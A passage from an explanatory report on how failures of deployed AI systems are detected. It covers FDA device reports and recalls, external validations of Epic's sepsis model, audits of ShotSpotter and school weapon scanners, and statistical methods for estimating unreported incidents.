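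Even if TruDi became less safe in 2021, the AI might not be the reason. Acclarent said its machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the alleged injuries involved the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software could have caused tracking errors, or the tracking could have failed for an unrelated reason.

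The reports justify an investigation but can't replace one, because investigators would also need the number of operations with each software version and the system's logs from the operations that went wrong. They could then check whether the displayed position was wrong and, if so, which component had produced the error.

### Why one report suits a broken part better than a wrong prediction

According to openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common problem in device reports from late April to late August 2026 was an implant failing to fuse with the bone, with 172,790 mentions. "Computer Software Problem" had 11,850 mentions. A surgeon can see that an implant has come loose, and that implant has failed regardless of what happens to other patients.

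A wrong prediction is harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have worked correctly, because its estimate implies a 20% chance of no disease.

The error is visible only across a group of patients, because no single result can prove it. Suppose the program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and only 30 have it. If the estimates were right, about 80 would have it, and chance alone would rarely bring the number below 70. The program is clearly miscalibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs.

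A smaller decline is even easier to miss. If a program that used to detect 90% of cases of a disease now detects 80%, a hospital with 20 such patients a year should expect four missed cases instead of two. But it would see four or more in about 13% of years even if the program had not changed, so its doctors would have little reason to suspect a problem. Across many hospitals with 1,000 such patients in total, missed cases would rise from about 100 to about 200, which chance could not explain.

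At least 16 reports to the FDA claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic already warns in its product literature that the monitors' AI can misclassify such events, so a single miss need not mean that the device has malfunctioned. The company told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 cases and found only one missed event, and that some of the others were due to problems displaying data. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. The reports do not include how many abnormal rhythms the monitors encountered, so they are not enough to establish whether the monitors miss more events than they should.

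An AI device can become less accurate without any change to its software. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the patients change. For example, a diabetes program developed on obese younger men might do worse on older men who are not obese, even if diabetes is equally common in both groups. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same measurements no longer imply the same risk. Neither change is an adverse event under the FDA's rules. A program can also do well overall but badly for one racial group, which no individual report would show.

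Doctors may also ignore a poor program. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that busy physicians find unhelpful and stop consulting. No patient suffers an injury that anyone could trace to the tool, so nobody files a report.

A single report can still expose a gross error. In one, a user of Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, complained that the software "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The user had apparently seen a recurring fault, and an engineer could try to reproduce it on the same images. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. To detect a gradual decline in a device's performance, hospitals need to compare its predictions with their own patients' outcomes, as some have done for the AI systems they bought.

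### What recalls show

Recalls can reveal failures that nobody reported, because a manufacturer may discover a fault through its own testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 of the devices had 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls, so recalls seem to capture wrong results better than the injury and malfunction reports do.

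The total counts a recall once for each device it covers, so one fault shared by several products appears several times. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the same process, called 510(k). Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require prospective testing on patients. The early recalls could mean that this process misses faults. But many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which would also raise the share of early ones.

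AI devices do not appear to be recalled more often than other devices overall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had been recalled, a lower rate than earlier research had found for other 510(k) devices. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their faults are harder to detect.

It is also uncertain whether clinical testing prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it. Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

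The difference was much less clear once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Devices whose public documents didn't make clear whether such a study existed had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so their risk could be slightly lower or much higher. Only 43 devices had been recalled, too few to estimate most effects precisely. The clearest effect was for products that combined software with hardware, which had about 4.5 times the recall risk of standalone software (range 1.9 to 10.7).

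The same study suggests that public reports are an unreliable warning of a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either MAUDE or a database of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Some of these devices may have reports under other product names. In other cases, the manufacturers may have found the faults themselves or learned of them from customers whose complaints never became public. The study also did not establish that the reports on the other 21 devices came before the recalls.

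### Proposals and the FDA's recent steps

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on AI devices. The updates would describe significant changes to the training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients receive similar results and report how accuracy differs between groups. This would give the agency some of the aggregate information that reports on individual patients lack. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed, or may not have the diagnoses it needs to measure accuracy, so hospitals would have to supply some of that data.

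They also suggest independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would improve the reports but delay them, possibly beyond the current 30-day limit. The FDA could avoid the delay by accepting an early report and requiring an independent finding later.

Lee and colleagues would set stricter conditions for market entry. The FDA could require testing on patients before devices enter the market, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for studying medical algorithms after approval in larger and more representative groups of patients, as researchers do with drugs.

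The FDA has taken some steps towards monitoring devices in use. In draft guidance from 2025, it advised manufacturers to have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan" to detect changes in performance, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. Congress then ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

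The FDA has also made it easier to change AI devices already on the market. Manufacturers can describe planned changes in advance and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make them without a new application each time. This lets them fix a device sooner when its performance declines. It also means two hospitals may report on different versions of the same device, which makes the missing column for software versions a bigger problem.

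Monitoring will also require staff who can interpret the results. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The unit had tested whether devices' performance deteriorated over time. A health department spokesperson said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices and continues to recruit experts in digital health.

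## Hospitals, auditors and schools that test the systems they bought

A hospital that compares an AI system's warnings with its own patient records can find errors that would never reach MAUDE. The records cover every patient, including those who got no warning, so the hospital can calculate error rates, which individual reports don't allow. Researchers did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm already in use at hundreds of US hospitals, and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported. City auditors and schools have tried similar checks on gunshot detectors and weapon scanners, but they have poorer records of what happened.

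### A sepsis alarm at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software. In 2018 it released a model that uses the data in a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the threshold score that triggers an alert.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, compared the scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They identified sepsis using federal surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The figures in the table are calculated from their published totals. An alert is a score of 6 or more, the threshold Michigan used.

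| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. This share, called sensitivity, was 33%, so the model missed two thirds of the cases. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis. This share, called positive predictive value, was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, enough for the researchers to worry that staff would start ignoring its alerts.

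Both figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) doesn't, because it measures how well the scores rank patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The Epic model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

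An alarm is most useful when it alerts doctors to something they don't already know. Only 183 of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged about 38 patients in total for each of those 183.

### Why Epic had reported better results

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap mainly to how Epic had defined sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis and learns nothing from the cases they miss.

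The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. A later study by Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began.

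Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began. Epic had apparently measured its model accurately, but missed the problem because it used a standard that was of limited use to hospitals. More reports from nurses might not have corrected this, because a nurse can tell that there are too many alerts but not that the developer has credited the model with diagnoses doctors had already made.

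Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic said that Michigan's threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This reasonably answers the complaint about too many alerts, although Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested. But a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at Michigan's, and changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC.

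Epic also denied that the model was secret, because customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. That access helps hospitals with the staff to run their own tests, but not patients or outside researchers. The Michigan researchers objected that companies were circulating confidential performance documents without peer review.

### Results from other hospitals

Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan's, but the results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, one of which covered nine hospitals, and estimated an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to how well the model would work at any one hospital.

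The original model did worst in two county emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so a typical alert came no earlier than the sepsis it was meant to predict.

Cull and colleagues, however, reported an AUC of 0.83 in 2023. They had identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, which supports Singh's explanation. They also found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But they compared the periods before and after the alert, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

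A result can also go out of date at the hospital that produced it. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model may have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed so much, or the alerts may have been no worse than before but harder for an overstretched staff to handle. The 2021 study does not show which explanation is right because its data ended before the pandemic.

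### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals train the new version on data from their own past patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version, although Epic may have had other reasons for making them.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far, covering 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The revised model did better than the original at every site and on every measure. The table shows how the revised model performed when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

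| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The highest AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, also doesn't guarantee the most reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

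The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. If Michigan's excluded patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the sepsis cases there. The model could hardly have predicted sepsis in people who arrived with it, but a hospital should know that the alarm won't help these patients.

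This time, Epic's own figures for the revised model, AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, were within the range that Wong and colleagues found. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, slightly above another set of Epic's figures. Training the model on local patients and using Epic's definition of sepsis probably both helped.

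The results changed with the definition of sepsis, even though the patients and scores were the same. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases among 198,494 encounters under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a federal surveillance definition and 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. With thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 6% or 7% under the other two definitions.

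Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, because a test that counts patients typically uses the highest score from each stay, and a system can score well on it even if most of its alerts were wrong.

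### When the alarm affects the record

Even complete hospital records can be a flawed standard for testing a sepsis model. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis, the records would wrongly show that the model was right not to raise an alert.

Using an alarm in patient care can also inflate its measured accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this problem but found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model came into use, so the effect was probably small.

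Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the model silently for more than five months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop. The model seems to rank patients fairly well before treatment, though part of its apparent performance may come from information that doctors generate once they are worried.

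Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives, and a silent test can't do so. To find out, a hospital would need to compare patients treated with and without the alerts.

The original model stayed in use after researchers published a poor result. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the revised version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. Michigan used the original to trigger alerts until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their findings. Each hospital now trains its own copy of the revised model, so a good result in Michigan or Boston is weaker evidence of how another hospital's copy performs, and hospitals would need to test again after retraining the model or adopting a new version.

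### Gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking, uses a network of microphones to locate gunfire. An algorithm flags suspicious sounds, a company employee listens to each recording, and police go to the location if the employee thinks the sound was a gunshot. Chicago agreed in 2018 to pay $33 million for three years of the service.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General compared ShotSpotter alerts with the outcomes that police recorded after responding. Police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, according to its report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). They recorded an outcome for 41,830 and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 10.9% of the responses with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all responses.

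In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking argues that the other 90% should not be read as false alarms, because a gunman may pick up the shell casings, witnesses may leave or refuse to talk, and officers may arrive late or have little time to search. The company says only 0.5% of alerts across all its customers over four years were false, a figure it attributes to the analytics firm Edgeworth.

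The company is right that police can find no evidence even when someone fired a gun, so the 10.9% is closer to a minimum for the share of alerts that were real. But to support its own figure, the company needs to explain how anyone confirmed gunfire in the cases where police found nothing, and its rebuttal doesn't. An officer who finds no evidence usually can't tell a false alert from a real shot, so a lack of complaints from police is weak evidence that the alerts are accurate.

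Researchers can usually tell from hospital records whether a patient who got no alert had sepsis. No city has a comparable record of every gunshot, so it is also hard to measure what share of gunfire ShotSpotter detects. The inspector general cited research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. But that research counted incidents using ShotSpotter's own data, so it isn't an independent check on ShotSpotter.

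The audit had stronger evidence about what the city got for its money. Even if every alert is real gunfire, police need to know how often responding leads them to a suspect, a weapon or a victim. The inspector general concluded that alerts rarely led to documented evidence of a gun crime and said the department's "record-keeping practices are obstructing a meaningful analysis", according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*. SoundThinking responded with its own analysis of city data, saying the system had alerted police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. Counting arrests and shell casings would be a poor way to measure that benefit.

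The inspector general also found evidence that some officers had begun to treat people differently in areas where alerts were frequent, a harm that accuracy figures would not measure.

New York City's comptroller used a similar standard and got a similar result. The comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) found that 13% of alerts matched confirmed shootings, and 20% did in the best month the auditors reviewed. The police department replied that it can confirm a shooting only when it finds evidence such as a casing, a firearm or property damage, and that officers deter crime by showing up, according to FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*. SoundThinking told Smart Cities Dive that the audit used the wrong measures.

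The most useful finding in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* may have been that ShotSpotter had met its contract's performance targets, which focused on missed shootings. In effect, the city had set a standard for the share of shootings the system detected but not for the share of its alerts that were correct. The company faced no penalty for false alerts, so it had a reason to send alerts for doubtful sounds. The comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract, mainly on the grounds that it broke the city's procurement rules, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

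### Weapon scanners in schools

Schools have even less to compare their systems with. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Evolv Technologies of falsely telling schools that its AI scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed knives and flagged students for carrying laptops and water bottles.

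One school learned of a miss in October 2022, when a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through the scanner. According to the FTC's complaint, increasing the sensitivity setting afterwards raised the false alarm rate to about 50%. Schools can measure false alarms because staff search the bags that the scanner flags. But a knife that gets through and stays in a bag leaves no record, so a school can't use its daily records to calculate the share of weapons the scanner detects. It would have to send test weapons through the scanner.

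Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners were effective.

Software from another company, Omnilert, searches security camera footage for guns. In October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police handcuffed and searched him and found that he had been holding a bag of Doritos. The school district's security staff had already reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and had reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help.

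Omnilert expressed regret but said its system had worked as intended by sending a possible threat to people for review. The search showed that the alert was false, and the district attributed part of the failure to its communications. To learn how often the software is wrong, the district would need to count all the alerts its staff reviewed, including those they cancelled without anyone calling the police.

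### Which hospitals run tests

Hospitals have the best records for testing models locally, but many don't use them. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

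Hospitals' testing of predictive AI increased from 2023 to 2024, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a brief by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 71% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had done so for bias, up from 44%. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few models raises the 2024 shares to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias.

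The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 15% of respondents said they didn't know whether the hospital had tested its models for accuracy. It also relied on hospitals' own descriptions, so a check of a few dozen charts and a study like Michigan's could both count as an evaluation.

Hospitals that don't belong to a larger system are the least likely to check the predictive AI they use. In 2024, 41% of the independent hospitals that used predictive AI had tested it for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in systems, and 31% had tested it for bias, compared with 62%. The rate of accuracy testing at independent hospitals had not improved since 2023. Only 38% of these independent hospitals monitored or evaluated models after introducing them.

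Nong and colleagues attributed the lack of testing to its cost, a shortage of technical skills and a lack of incentives, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported that wealthier hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Hospitals that buy finished products have the most need to check the vendor's claims but are often the least able to do so. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* describes a similar shortage of staff and funding in rural health care.

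Hospitals are also adopting tools that are harder to test this way. By 2025, 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of conversations with patients. Hospitals can compare a sepsis score with a later diagnosis, but to check a drafted note, someone has to listen to the recording or ask the people who were there.

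Extra staff would not be enough for the smallest hospitals to test the model, because they have too few patients. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals. Together they had 19 sepsis cases in more than five months, under the definition based on Medicare's rules. If a hospital has ten cases and the model catches six, the model's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. That range includes both the original model's result at Michigan and the result of a much better alarm, so the hospital would need years of its own records, or other hospitals' data, to tell them apart.

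## What reports can prove

A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to tell a good alarm from a poor one, but it knows how many patients it treated. A fire department or complaint office usually knows only how many reports it has received. Researchers in drug safety, workplace safety and city management have developed methods for learning from such counts, but each relies on assumptions that often don't hold for AI failures.

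### Three reasons for a rising count

The three things that a count of reports combines can be written as a formula:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

In the invented example below, robotaxis meet fire crews 10,000 times in a year and get in the way 2% of the time. Crews report a quarter of those cases. Doubling any one of these three numbers would double the number of reports.

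| Invented scenario | Encounters | Failure rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 2% | 25% | 50 |
| Twice as many encounters | 20,000 | 2% | 25% | 100 |
| Worse software | 10,000 | 4% | 25% | 100 |
| Crews more willing to report | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |

The number of reports can also stay the same while the system gets worse. If the failure rate doubles but tired crews file half as many reports per failure, the department still receives 50 reports.

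Some reports describe failures that never happened, and the formula doesn't account for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed the increase on abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). If the bureau is right, the doubling is weak evidence that financial companies treated people worse.

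When a camera records every stop, the share of violations reported stays fairly steady, whereas complaints tend to rise with publicity. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore more reliable in Austin, where the school district counted 1.5 violations a week before Waymo finished its repair and five in roughly five school weeks afterwards. If the true rate had stayed at 1.5 a week, there would still be about a one in four chance of counting five or fewer in that period, so the lower count was weak evidence that violations had become rarer.

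Waymo reported no citations between March and November 2026, which is stronger evidence because that period covers about 20 school weeks. If the cars had still been committing one violation every five weeks, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. Both calculations assume that the cars met buses about equally often throughout and that the district kept reviewing its footage in the same way.

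### One district or fifty

A failure can happen many times across a country but too rarely in any single town for anyone there to notice a pattern. If it happens in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car illegally passes a bus once in every 10,000 encounters, and that a district's buses have 2,000 of these encounters a year. The district has an 18% chance of seeing at least one violation that year. Fifty such districts have 100,000 encounters, so they should expect ten violations and are almost certain to see at least one.

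About nine of the fifty districts will have at least one violation on video, and probably no more than one will have two. If the districts don't share what they see, most of the nine could reasonably dismiss theirs as a fluke. Someone who collected all ten videos could look for what they had in common.

Under-reporting weakens the advantage of pooling. If people report only one violation in ten, the fifty districts together would receive one report on average and have a 37% chance of receiving none.

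The calculation also assumes that the failure is equally likely everywhere. In Joppa, Maryland, several Teslas ran red lights at the same intersection, a pattern that would be easier to see in local records than in a national average. Anyone who pools reports therefore needs to keep each report's exact location.

### Comparing one product with others

Even large sets of reports seldom come with a count of how many times the product was used. Drug safety researchers partly avoid this problem by checking whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Their usual measure is the reporting odds ratio, which *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* calculates from a two-by-two table. The example here applies the ratio to a surgical navigation device, using invented numbers.

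| | Reports of a wrong position | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation device | A = 30 | B = 70 |
| All other devices | C = 200 | D = 3,800 |

The ratio is (A ÷ B) ÷ (C ÷ D), or AD ÷ BC, which is 8.1 here. To allow for chance, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval:

e^(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D))

This gives a range of 5.2 to 12.8. Researchers treat a ratio as a signal if the lower end of its range is above 1, so the device's ratio would easily qualify.

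If news coverage doubles every kind of report about the device, A and B both double and the ratio stays the same. The method fails when publicity affects one kind of report more than others. Lawsuits over wrong positions, like those over the TruDi system, might double A alone, which would raise the ratio to 16 even if the device had not changed. A device that seldom fails in other ways will also have a high ratio, because B is small.

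Duplicate and incomplete reports also distort the ratio. According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, such comparisons are valuable for generating hypotheses but have limited ability to separate true signals from noise.

Some evidence suggests that high ratios reflect real risks. Macia-Martinez and colleagues found that the ratios for 15 pairs of drugs and side effects correlated with the risks found in observational studies. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* points out that the researchers had chosen pairs for which there was already good evidence of harm. Their result therefore doesn't show how many signals are false alarms.

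### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Investigators can estimate the total number of incidents of one kind, including those nobody recorded, by comparing two incomplete lists of them. If the lists contain n1 and n2 incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is n1 × n2 ÷ m. Biologists first used this method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch had marks.

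*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) compared two records of deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national death register 141, with 98 on both lists. The death register therefore included 57% of the deaths known to the inspectorate. If it also included 57% of all deaths at work, the total was 171 × 141 ÷ 98, or about 246.

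The researchers then linked these lists with two registers of compensation claims and found 246 deaths, exactly as estimated. The match was partly luck, because pairing the inspectorate's list with a different register gave an estimate of 265. Also, 58 of the 246 deaths were on only one of the four registers, so a few others were probably on none. But both estimates were much more accurate than the inspectorate's count, which missed about 30% of the known deaths even though the law required employers to report them.

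Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, used the method to measure under-reporting at a French hospital. Experts reviewed the records of patients with sudden kidney injury and found 460 cases that a drug had probably caused. Clinicians had reported 67 cases to the drug safety system, including 59 that the experts also found. The method, with a small correction, gave an estimated total of 521 cases. The record review had found 88% of these and the reports only 13%, although French law requires health professionals to report such reactions. The review took a lot of work because only 80 of the 460 records had a code for a drug reaction.

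The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low if incidents on one list are more likely to be on the other, and too high if they are less likely. Clinicians at the French hospital were more likely to report severe cases. If staff were also more likely to code severe cases in the records, the true total was above 521.

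The same problem would arise with robotaxis. In another invented example, a fire department lists 40 blocked engines, the company's log lists 100, and 20 are on both, so the formula gives 200 incidents. But 10 of the shared incidents are in the company's log only because a firefighter phoned to report them. Without those calls, the log would have 90 incidents, the overlap would be 10, and the estimate would be 360. A hotline could therefore make a two-list estimate far too low.

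The two best-known public databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to the method. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The databases define an incident differently, and some entries combine several events, so it is hard to tell which incidents appear in both. Both also depend heavily on news coverage, which skews such databases towards large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Incidents that never made the news are probably missing from both, and the formula cannot correct for that.

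Aviation researchers ran into an extreme version of the problem with a merged set of accident records from many countries, described in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). They had planned to estimate how many accidents the set missed by comparing it with two global lists, but they had already copied both lists into it. They dropped the estimate because the overlap would have measured how well they had copied the data.

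### Which neighbourhoods under-report

New York City residents can report a fallen tree or broken pavement through the city's 311 service. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used duplicate reports, which an office counting incidents would normally discard, to tell these two cases apart.

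The first report establishes that a tree has fallen. The city can use any further reports of the same tree to estimate how quickly people in that area report fallen trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city follows ten fallen trees for five days each after the first report and receives 25 more reports. Over those 50 days of observation, that is one report per tree every two days. If people report at a constant rate, the first report probably also came about two days after the tree fell, on average.

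The researchers applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that people took 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in poor condition in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less visible problem, such as roots damaging a sewer, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer or whiter, or that had more college graduates. Chicago also had large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the links with residents' characteristics differed.

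Slow reporting adds to delays in the city's response. In Manhattan, the typical high-risk problem was resolved within two days of occurring, but in Queens it took up to 14 days. New York's parks department is considering inspecting areas where reports come slowly, without waiting for complaints, and giving priority to problems that have probably gone unreported the longest.

Austin's log of robotaxi incidents relies partly on 3-1-1 calls, so a map of the complaints may partly show which residents are most likely to call. The city could check for this bias if it kept duplicate calls about the same stalled car. This check works only for events that several people can see and report independently. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. A chatbot's bad advice to one person is also private.

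Cities can also check places that nobody has complained about. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million New York reports with inspections not prompted by complaints, including rat inspections of randomly selected blocks. A school district could review a random sample of its bus footage.

### A test that runs as reports arrive

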